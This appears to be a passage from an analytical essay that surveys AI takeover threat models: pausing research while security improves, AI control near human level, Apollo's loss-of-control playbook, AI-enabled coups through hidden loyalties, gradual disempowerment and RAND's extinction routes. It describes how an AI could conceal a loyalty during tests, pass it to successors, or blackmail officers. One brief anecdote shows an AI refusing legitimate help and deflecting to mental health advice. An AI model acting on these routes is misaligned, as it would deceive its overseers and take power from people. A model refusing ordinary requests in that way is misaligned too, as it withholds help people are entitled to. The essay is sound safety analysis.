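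A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Research ideas are harder to protect, because employees carry them in their heads and discuss them in messages. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, and could have extracted most of the companies' algorithmic work. Christiano estimates that fixing security would take months, perhaps six to twelve. Since he also sees a meaningful risk of takeover within six to twelve months, a company that waited for an alarming result before improving its security would probably finish too late.

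He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, including those for pretraining and reinforcement learning, until they can protect the results. Companies could keep using and studying their current models. In the lectures he asked for a broader slowdown, which would also mean not training bigger and smarter models. He said the world may already be moving too fast for its brakes, and should slow down while it builds better ones.

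Karnofsky's playbook is more hopeful about security. He thinks companies could make stealing a powerful AI difficult and unreliable, even for a state, and that a delay of a few months per attempt could matter a great deal. A thief might also need the surrounding software and working methods to get the full benefit of the weights. But this protection is weak if intruders can read a company's internal code and messages, as Christiano says they recently could.

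Better security would help against both human thieves and an AI that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. It would help less against an AI that uses the access its developer has given it to take over the company from inside. Security also protects a lead only if rivals depend on copying. Rivals who could make the same discoveries themselves within a few months would catch up during a year's pause by the leaders without stealing anything, but a pause would also slow rivals who mostly borrow the leaders' ideas. Much of the argument over Christiano's proposal is about how much rivals depend on the leaders, which may differ between companies.

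Christiano admits that few people share his view. Anyone who agrees with Erdil that the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is 20 percent has less reason to stop research while security catches up, though better security would still be worth having. The subtitle of Erdil's debate with Kokotajlo raises a political objection, that if developers pause now, people still won't understand what is at stake. A pause that ends before the public sees the danger could be hard to repeat. Christiano would presumably reply that by the time the danger is obvious, the models may already have been stolen.

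### Obstacles outside the computer

Steckler most doubts the last step of Christiano's route. He once commanded a company with roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and he says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People guard and operate most of its equipment, which generally has no internet connection. Even drones described as "AI-enabled" are largely flown by pilots, use narrow software instead of general models, and need crews to launch them.

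An AI could take control of such a force only after the force had changed a great deal, and armies change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made mounted cavalry obsolete. The country's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler accepts that an AI might get past any one of these obstacles, but thinks it is very unlikely to get past all of them while people are becoming more alert to the danger.

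Steckler's evidence is strong against a takeover within the next year that relies on military hardware. In Cotra's story, which he quotes, governments and militaries have come to depend fully on AI by the time it seizes power. That would take either much longer than a year or a much faster transformation than any large army has managed. His evidence is weaker against an AI that works through people. Helicopters without an internet connection still have pilots who follow orders, and an AI that could confuse or blackmail the people who give those orders wouldn't have to hack anything. It would also be wrong to multiply together the AI's chances of overcoming every obstacle, because it needs only one route to succeed, and the ability to fool one institution would help it fool others.

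Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that most extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how AI becomes misaligned and two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. Kaveh, a physicist, thinks chess is a bad guide to the physical world. A better chess player can be expected to win by some route nobody has foreseen, but hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and people are likely to notice preparations for a worldwide attack. This is a serious objection to predictions of extinction by 2030, though it leaves open a takeover in Christiano's sense, in which people might go on doing the hauling.

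Patel thinks smaller disasters would come before an AI takeover. If an AI killed a thousand people to raise a company's quarterly profits, he would expect society to solve the problem or stop development before that happened. Greenblatt considers it plausible that such incidents would lead to a real solution. But companies might train away the visible cases without removing the cause, and the United States and China might keep developing AI because each feared the other. Incidents could then become rarer but more severe, making it hard to judge whether things were improving.

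### Control near the human level

If a takeover by somewhat superhuman AI is difficult, people have a period in which they can use capable AI while limiting what it can do. Advocates of control want to use that period for safety research. Karnofsky wrote that there might be only months between roughly human-level AI and something far more capable, but AI could do a lot of work in those months. A careful developer with a lead of several months could run a huge amount of automated alignment research. If the research failed, the same AI might at least produce convincing evidence of the danger.

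At most, Karnofsky hoped for an environment secure enough to contain misaligned AI significantly more capable than people, "though probably not unboundedly" so, and he called even this somewhat far-fetched. He also distinguished two kinds of feedback loop. AI systems might multiply in number while staying near the human level, which would be easier to manage, or each system might become much more capable. He thought the second, more dangerous kind was more likely, though he found this hard to judge.

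Critics think the manageable period will be too short to be of much use. If general ability follows the pattern that MIRI sees in Go, a developer could control its near-human systems perfectly and still lose control of the next one. The comparison is imperfect, because a general AI can be superhuman at one task and mediocre at another. But the abilities that strain control may arrive before those that make AI most useful for safety research. When Greenblatt put AI at the level of a mediocre human researcher in machine learning in the August interview, AI agents had already hacked real companies.

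A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let the controllable range be the stretch of AI progress between systems good enough to do useful safety research and systems that no limits can hold, measured in years at the old pace. Faster capability research shortens the time AI spends in this range, while faster safety research gets more done in each month. So:

safety work done = width of range × (speed of safety research ÷ speed of capability research)

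The table gives the result in months of safety research at today's rate, for a wide range and a narrow one, both with invented widths.

| Capability research | Safety research | Range of 2 years | Range of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the old pace | 10 times | 24 months of work | 3 months |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7 months | Under 1 month |
| 2 times | 3 times | 36 months | 4.5 months |
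| Old pace, after a deliberate slowdown | 3 times | 72 months | 9 months |

Suppose aligning the next generation would take two years of work at today's rate. With the wide range, control provides enough time in every case except the one where capability research speeds up much more than safety research. With the narrow range, it never provides enough time. A fast takeoff therefore doesn't by itself make control futile if AI speeds up both kinds of research equally.

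Greenblatt gives a reason to expect it won't. AI does best at research that people can check quickly, such as making a model score higher on a test. Much safety work is subtle and hard to check, so AI may do it carelessly or produce something that only looks finished. Human reviewers then become the bottleneck. He expects the full automation of AI research to bring perhaps four or five years of progress in one year. At that rate, a two-year range would last about five months. Even honest and careful AIs might report that they can't align their successors in time and need governments to slow AI development.

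Control is necessary if near-human AI may be misaligned and the capability range in which control works is wide enough for these systems to do the work of making later ones safe. It is optional if near-human systems turn out to be well aligned. If the range is very narrow, control is nearly useless for making later systems safe, though it might still prevent harm from earlier ones and reveal problems that justify stopping. A deliberate slowdown makes control more valuable because it gives developers more time with systems they can still control.

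### Apollo Research's playbook

Nobody knows exactly how capable an AI can become before it can no longer be controlled. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, tried to design safeguards that don't depend on knowing this limit. In its *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that published definitions of loss of control differ on how capable an AI must be. Some refer to superintelligence, while one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The team also judged that researchers understand too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control.

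They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard each would be to stop, using economic damage as a rough stand-in for severity. From this they derived three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The boundaries are approximate, and the scheme leaves out the gradual loss of human influence because its outcome is so uncertain.

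The safeguards concern three things that people decide about an AI system:

| Factor | Meaning | What Stix and colleagues advise |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | What the system is for and where it runs | Decide whether the use is high-stakes, and check whether one failure could spread to other systems |
| Affordances | The resources and opportunities it has to affect the world | Ask whether the task needs each one, and what harm it could make possible |
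| Permissions | What it has authority to do with them | Grant the minimum the task requires, and weigh the benefits of more freedom against the loss of oversight |

A hospital, for example, could let an AI read appointment records but not change prescriptions, without having to settle whether the AI was superhuman. The advice is therefore usable now, while researchers still disagree about thresholds. It also helps protect against ordinary faults. Stix and colleagues stress that even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the need for limits.

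Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to give AI more access in more important places, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". In that state, AI systems have, or could obtain, everything they need to cause a loss of control except a trigger, which could be misalignment or a simple malfunction. People would have to prevent a loss of control indefinitely, through threat modelling, rules about acceptable uses, emergency plans, testing, monitoring and control. Stix and colleagues also warn that a highly advanced AI might manipulate its users into granting more access, so a limit on access that works at one level of capability may fail at a higher one.

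The playbook lists AI research and development, where Christiano's route begins, among the high-stakes uses. Minimum permissions would also hinder a developer most in this work, because an agent that isn't allowed to start experiments or edit training code can't do much AI research. A company racing its rivals has a strong reason to allow both.

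## Coups and gradual loss of influence when the AI obeys

Two threat models assume an AI that obeys more or less perfectly. In the first, a small group uses it to carry out a coup. A president or chief executive who planned to seize power would want such an AI and could loosen the limits on it. In the second, people lose their influence without anyone planning it, because governments and companies gradually stop needing them.

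### Coups that need few people

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have often failed because they need many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but units that were supposed to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Officials can also leak a plan, work slowly or resign. AI systems that replaced these soldiers and officials would not resist in any of these ways unless someone had trained them to.

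A plot with fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot with 100 members then has a 13 percent chance of staying secret, while a plot with five has a 90 percent chance. The true figures would differ because real plotters choose their allies carefully. Replacing people with AI would still remove most of the potential informers.

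Davidson and colleagues describe three ways obedient AI could enable a coup. In one, a head of state could order the army and the ministries to replace staff with AI that obeys the head of state personally. Each replacement might pass for modernisation. The AI military force wouldn't have to be large, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

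A developer could instead build a hidden loyalty into the AI. The AI would pass its safety tests and work normally for its customers, perhaps including the armed forces, until the person it secretly served needed it. If it also helped to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, much as Agent-4 shapes its successor in *AI 2027*, except that here a human would benefit.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems and use them to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones. Faster progress makes this more dangerous. If a company released its models three months after finishing them and progress became ten times faster, the public would be behind by as much progress as used to take two and a half years. In the extreme case, the company's leaders would have a decisive strategic advantage.

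The three routes need different levels of capability:

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | What has to happen first | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one leader | The work of soldiers and officials, about as well as people do it | The army and ministries hand over many jobs | AI that refuses unlawful orders, whoever gives them |
| Hidden loyalty | Conceal its loyalty during tests and recognise when to act | Important institutions come to trust the system | Independent audits |
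| Exclusive access | Outperform the best experts at tasks such as hacking and strategy | One group gets well ahead, or keeps its best models to itself | Shared access |

None of these routes requires new physics. The first doesn't require superintelligence either, but it does require an army that has changed a great deal, and Steckler's examples suggest that armies change slowly. Ministries might change faster, since much of their work already happens on computers. Exclusive access is the only route that depends heavily on a fast takeoff.

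### Rules, audits and shared access

Law-following AI would refuse to help anyone, including its developer and the head of state, break the law. It would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provided in 1991. The hardest cases are constitutional crises in which both sides say the law supports them or a leader has already changed the law. The rule also has to bind the staff who can retrain the model. A company could require several people to approve any change to a model's training, and could keep records that none of them can delete.

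This safeguard can conflict with control, because a misaligned AI that is allowed to refuse its developer's orders could use the law as an excuse to resist correction. Developers could let the AI decline tasks but never resist being shut down or retrained. However, a plotter with enough authority could then retrain it to comply.

Audits for hidden loyalties face the same difficulty as tests for misalignment, because a model might misbehave only when a real coup begins. But somebody has to plant a hidden loyalty, so auditors can look for suspicious training data and unexplained changes as well as suspicious behaviour. A company could also have one team plant a loyalty in a test model and see whether another team finds it. If an older AI passed on a hidden loyalty, auditors might have to go back several generations to find its source.

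Shared access means giving courts, legislatures and other companies AI systems about as strong as those available to the people they are supposed to check. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty built into one developer's systems cannot spread through the whole state.

These measures would also help against AI takeover. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant remarks that a successful coup would be encouraging evidence about alignment, since the AI would have taken over a country and handed it to the person who asked for it. But anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI with enormous power and could hardly use other people to supervise it. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, the plotters would already have given it most of the power it needed to take over.

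### The Production Web

People can also lose power to companies that are only trying to keep up with their competitors. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) includes a story called the Production Web. Several software companies start selling AI management assistants, and managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that are slow to automate fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other, and within a few years they cover mining, construction, energy and manufacturing and need nothing from outside the group. They replace nearly all of their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

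For a while, people are delighted with the extremely cheap goods. The low prices make it hard to bring an antitrust case, because American courts mainly ask whether consumers have suffered. Regulators can't follow the transactions because they happen too fast and in digital currencies. Board members no longer know whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

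In Critch's second version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate too, and governments demand better reports on the companies' activities. Some countries loosen their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. All three versions end the same way because competition keeps pushing towards faster production, no matter who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the easiest way to keep that person away from the restaurant may be to change the whole group's plans.

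Under this threat model, shutting down one reckless company achieves little, because another takes its place. Critch thinks people need both rules that reduce the pressure to compete and AI systems that strongly prefer not to push humans aside. He admits that nobody has worked out how much competition is tolerable in a given industry.

The AI in the Production Web is obedient only in a narrow sense. It does what its training rewarded, which was roughly to maximise production, and that is far from what people want. Better alignment might therefore prevent the story's ending. People might also stop companies from using up the oxygen, since there would be lawsuits and protests long before anyone suffocated. These would work early on, but much less well once automated companies controlled the media and people could no longer enforce court judgments against them.

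### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument that relies less on AI having the wrong goals. They point out that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a general strike can bring them down. If AI does the work, people keep their legal rights but lose much of the leverage that made others respect those rights.

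States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and many of them give citizens little say. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies could end up in a similar position. It could also use AI to replace police officers and civil servants who might object to its orders.

Losing influence in one area can cause people to lose it in others. Companies that profit from automation can afford more lobbying, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to regulate them lightly. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch, which could make these changes seem normal. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the paper's co-author David Duvenaud warns that ideas could start to spread from machine to machine and drift in directions that harm people.

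Money alone may not protect people from this kind of cultural influence. Kulveit gives the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan. The people behind them have almost no economic power, yet they influence political debate in the United States, even among its richest citizens.

How much influence people lose depends on how strongly the three areas are connected. Suppose people lose ten points of influence over the economy, and each point lost in any area leads to the loss of another half point elsewhere. The losses eventually add up to 20 points. If each point lost leads to the loss of another 0.9 points, they add up to 100. These figures are invented, and we don't know which is closer to the truth.

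Davidson raises the good objection that people start out with power in all three areas, so their power in each could help them keep it in the others. For example, voters could tax automated companies and use the money to support people who had lost their jobs. Strong connections between the areas amplify a recovery as much as a decline. The argument therefore needs something that keeps reducing people's influence, and the most plausible cause is competition between companies and between countries.

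Kulveit and colleagues assume no sudden jump in AI capabilities, but their scenario does require continued progress. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of several gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. This assumption is substantial because the loss of influence could stop if mass unemployment led voters to slow automation while their votes still mattered.

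If people lose influence slowly, they have plenty of time to respond but no clear warning, such as an AI being caught sabotaging a safety test. Governments would have to watch figures such as the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and how often officials overrule an AI's advice. None of these has an obvious danger level. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to estimate how much influence people have lost, and want governments to protect human influence directly. Controlling individual AI systems would do little to prevent the loss, because the systems are already obeying.

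### Would good advice be enough?

Critics of the paper think aligned AI would solve the problem. Before changing how a company or government works, its leaders could ask an AI adviser what would happen. If the adviser honestly answered that they would lose all their power, they would do something else. Self-interest would be enough to stop them, since shareholders and presidents want to keep what they have.

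Kulveit replies that this exaggerates how much freedom leaders have. Prime ministers and chief executives often serve the institutions they appear to direct, and one who put human influence ahead of growth might soon lose the job. An AI adviser may also answer to someone other than the person it advises. Kulveit imagines asking an AI how to avoid gradual disempowerment. The AI confirms that the danger is real and that the government needs radical reform, but says it can't help destabilise a government and offers mental health advice instead. Law-following AI, which is useful against a coup, could refuse in the same way.

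Good information may not lead to action either, as with climate change. A discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* includes an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives, who can see that other people care only about the city's growth, but knowing this doesn't give the representatives the power to stop the growth.

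The paper's defenders illustrate competitive pressure with two rival teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its human members stay in charge. The defenders expect Team A to win and its human members to lose control. Duvenaud likewise tells Wiblin that competition can create a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned.

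One critic answers that B's AI could compete just as hard and still let its owners decide how to use what it gains. Keeping a few people alive and in charge would take very few resources. If B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, B wins half the time.

But if B must first spend a month making its AI safe, it stays ahead only when its lead is more than a month, which has a probability of one third. If the month's work also has a 50 percent chance of failing, B wins with a safe AI only one time in six. If the next generation of AI needed another month of equally uncertain work, the chance would drop to one in 24. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether alignment work has to be done once or repeated. The critic expects to do it once, and calls the other case a failure of alignment.

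Kulveit offers Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, as a precedent for gradual loss of influence. It grew out of bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a real say in how to spend the money and now has almost none. Kulveit suggests that AI could someday collect income in humanity's name in the same way. But this precedent may fit an open struggle better than a gradual decline, since Charles I was executed after losing a civil war and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

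In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that if alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and asks why we can't deal with problems as they appear.

The critics make a strong case that some people would stay in power, but a much weaker one that most people would. An owner with a loyal AI has no need to share its profits, and someone who lives on savings or state payments can't go back to work if the money stops. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over everyone else. The second version would leave most people in much the same position as a successful coup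 would.

### Few developers or many

The best protection against a coup, spreading advanced AI across many companies, can make other dangers worse. If only two companies could build the most advanced AI, inspectors could watch both closely, and the two could agree to slow down, but very few people would control the strongest systems. Twenty such companies could check one another's power, but they would be harder to inspect and would race each other more intensely.

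| Danger | Few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Easier to monitor and pause | More pressure to cut corners, and more chances for one developer to fail |
| Coup | A few people control the strongest systems, and one hidden loyalty could reach most institutions | Rivals can detect or resist a plot, though more people are in a position to try one |
| Gradual loss of influence | The state may come to depend on one or two companies | Stronger pressure to replace people |

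*AI 2027*'s slowdown ending is an example of this conflict, since closing down OpenBrain's competitors gives more time for alignment work but leaves a small committee in charge.

One way to ease the conflict is to separate building AI from using and overseeing it. A country could allow only two heavily inspected training sites but give courts, legislators, opposition parties and rival companies access to the finished models. These groups could use the models over a secure connection without receiving the weights, so this needn't make theft much easier. Access would have to be a legal right that somebody could enforce, because otherwise the people who control the models could cut everyone else off just before a coup.

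The threat model determines which danger deserves more weight. Someone who expects alignment to be very hard has good reason to prefer a few closely watched developers. If alignment is easy, the people in charge of AI become the greater worry, and having many developers makes more sense. But many developers offer less protection in a fast takeoff, when even 19 rivals may be too weak to stop a developer that is three months ahead.

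## Technological ceilings: prevention or resilience

Whether 19 rivals can stop a developer that is three months ahead depends on what the developer can do with those three months. The rivals lose if the lead yields a weapon that nobody can defend against, but they have a good chance if it yields slightly better factories. The difference comes from the technological ceiling, which is the most that even a very capable AI can achieve.

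This ceiling is separate from any limit on intelligence itself. A careful child can always force a draw against a superintelligence at noughts and crosses, because playing better than that gives no advantage, but the same child would lose every game of chess. An AI could keep getting smarter and still achieve little in parts of the world that resemble noughts and crosses. Some ceilings limit only speed. Physics may allow a machine that would still take ten years to build and test, and defenders could use that time to prepare.

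### When one failure is enough

People who expect a high technological ceiling mostly worry about things that can multiply. Engineered pathogens need the least new equipment, since the victims' own bodies produce the copies. The self-replicating machines that Yudkowsky and MIRI describe would be harder to invent but could do far more. A robot industry that builds its own factories, as in *AI 2027*, is closer to existing technology than those machines.

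A gram of machinery that doubled its mass every day would exceed a million tonnes after 40 days, if it had enough material and energy and could shed its waste heat. Some bacteria copy themselves much faster, so such growth is physically possible. But bacteria soon run out of food, and nobody knows whether a machine could multiply as quickly while also carrying out an AI's instructions. A robot industry might take a year to double, and its factories would be visible.

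If an attack could kill everyone, defenders would have to stop every attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of attempts | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Prevention reduces the number of attempts, by stopping people from building dangerous AI or limiting who has it, while resilience makes each attempt less likely to succeed. In the table, a tenfold improvement in either does about the same good. People who expect a high ceiling doubt that resilience could achieve close to a tenfold improvement against a superintelligence. If most attempts would succeed whatever the defenders did, safety would depend on preventing every attempt.

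One expert draws this conclusion in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026), calling other efforts at resilience meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true of measures that only help people recover. But air filters and secure software could stop an attack from succeeding, so they are worthless only if the technological ceiling is high.

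### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. MIRI worries mainly about an AI's goals because it expects a sufficiently capable AI to gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep capable AI from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

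Their main evidence is how slowly people put earlier technologies to use. AlphaZero, an AI that plays board games, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by learning from experience, but this took over two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies will limit how much anyone can speed those up.

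They also doubt that AI can far surpass people at some skills that takeover stories depend on. They predict it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Human forecasters may already be close to the limit of accuracy, because events are partly random. If the prediction about persuasion is right, an AI would find it harder to recruit army officers, but not impossible, because an officer offered money or a government post wouldn't be acting against self-interest.

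Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI's harms and benefits come mainly from how people use it.

If sudden, total defeat is very unlikely, society can survive some damage and learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to put most defences close to where the harm would occur. A marketer and a fraudster can send a model the same request for a persuasive email, so the model can't distinguish them, but an email filter can catch the fraud. Suppliers can likewise screen orders for materials usable in a biological weapon.

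The same reasoning makes them oppose non-proliferation, which means limiting how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Governments could attempt this with licences, export controls or a ban on publishing model weights. But many organisations already know how to build capable models, so enforcement would have to become harsher as the cost of building them fell. If everyone relied on a few models, a flaw in one could expose all its users, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that had relied on keeping the technology scarce would also be unprepared for a leak or theft.

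Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would help wherever the ceiling lies, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They admit that others, such as promoting open models and competition, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open models, because nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have copied them. Restrictions are easier to reverse in principle, though a government that gained power from them might not want to lift them.

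The essay also explicitly leaves out military AI, which makes it a weaker answer to *AI 2027*, where the United States and China build robots because they fear each other's armies.

### Attackers do not wait for adoption

The journalist Derek Thompson challenged this view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its unexpected dangers in hacking and biology justify extraordinary government action.

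In that reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process by which companies adopt new technology. The slow adoption of electricity is therefore no reassurance about misuse. Their case for resilience against misuse depends instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about software security. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find flaws on a scale no unaided person could match. These tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. But the transition was painful. When worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the upper hand for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power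 grids to be at real risk now.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that non-proliferation can keep a dangerous capability out of general use for a few months at most. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and AI has no comparable bottleneck. A delay of that length would achieve little on its own but could matter a lot if defenders used it to repair the most important systems. They accept this argument when it is made for testing models before release, so they mainly object to relying on restrictions permanently.

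Resilience is politically harder than restriction because it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a handful of companies with an order. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is not known for being good at the harder option. If that does not change, resilience may be the better policy on paper but offer less protection than a crude restriction that the government enforces.

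People can also support resilience for the opposite reason. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI is a normal technology but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that AI is so unusual that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

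Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between these views. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, repeating the definition from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks such AI could not transform the world instantly, but he also rejects the idea that it would add very little. He suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task benefits from more intelligence when everything else stays the same.

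*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive page about the earlier essay, lists his five limiting factors. The examples here are only illustrations:

- Experiments take time. Cells and animals grow at their own pace.
- Some data do not exist yet. Nobody can deduce the result of a measurement that depends on unknown details.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex. Small errors in today's weather data ruin a forecast for next month.
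- People impose constraints. They pass laws, refuse to take part or keep to old habits.
- Physical laws are absolute. No signal can travel faster than light.

Amodei estimates that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, roughly ten times the normal speed. This assumes that AI can eliminate most of the time spent on experiments. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 4 years of thinking and 8 of experiments and trials. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would make development only 1.5 times as fast. For a tenfold gain, it would also have to cut the 8 years of experiments and trials to about 1.2, by running more of them at once, replacing them with simulations or choosing them better.

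Some readers think he is still too cautious. In a forum discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asks how anyone can be confident that these bottlenecks will hold when AI could put more intellectual labour into avoiding them than civilisation has put into any topic so far. Another notes that Amodei himself credits the greatest advances in biotechnology to a few general tools that overcame complexity and missing data. If AI could invent such tools in other fields, those ceilings might rise too. Both objections are reasonable for limits set by complexity and data, but more effort would not change the limits set by physics.

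### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American think tank, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Their first author, Michael Vermeer, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

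They examined three routes. Vermeer's article and the passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) give these results:

| Route | Main obstacle | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone, contaminate all farmland or raise as much ash as the impact that killed the dinosaurs | No plausible way to cause extinction |
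| Pathogens | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI reached them too | Possible; the team could not determine how likely |
| Geoengineering | Somebody would have to make a few hundred megatons of extremely potent greenhouse gases without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear |

Killing the last survivors is the hardest part of the pathogen route. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995 percent. The RAND team notes that the disease would not have to be so lethal if an attacker combined it with other methods, such as firing nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres.

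According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the objective of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Today's AI clearly can't keep running without people. If a pandemic killed enough of them, the power stations and data centres would almost certainly shut down before the AI could kill the rest. But this obstacle could shrink. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that a software update might one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI.

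Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first two would remove possible weapons, and surveillance would give people earlier warning of a disease, whoever released it.

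The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing extinction.

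The example shows that the RAND study set a much higher bar than a takeover requires. It doesn't show that 1,150 deaths would be enough for an AI, because the Dutch were already losing to an invading army that could have bombed more cities. An AI would need some equally credible threat. The Observatory also points out that a superintelligence wouldn't be limited to RAND's three routes. A study of specific routes can show that a danger exists, but it can't rule out methods nobody has thought of.

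People might lose control to AI without any attack. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes work with the mathematician Alvin Moon on how AI could erode people's ability to set their own goals. Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear moment when people lose that ability. Such a loss requires no pathogen or robot army, so a low ceiling on weapons technology offers little protection against it.

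### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

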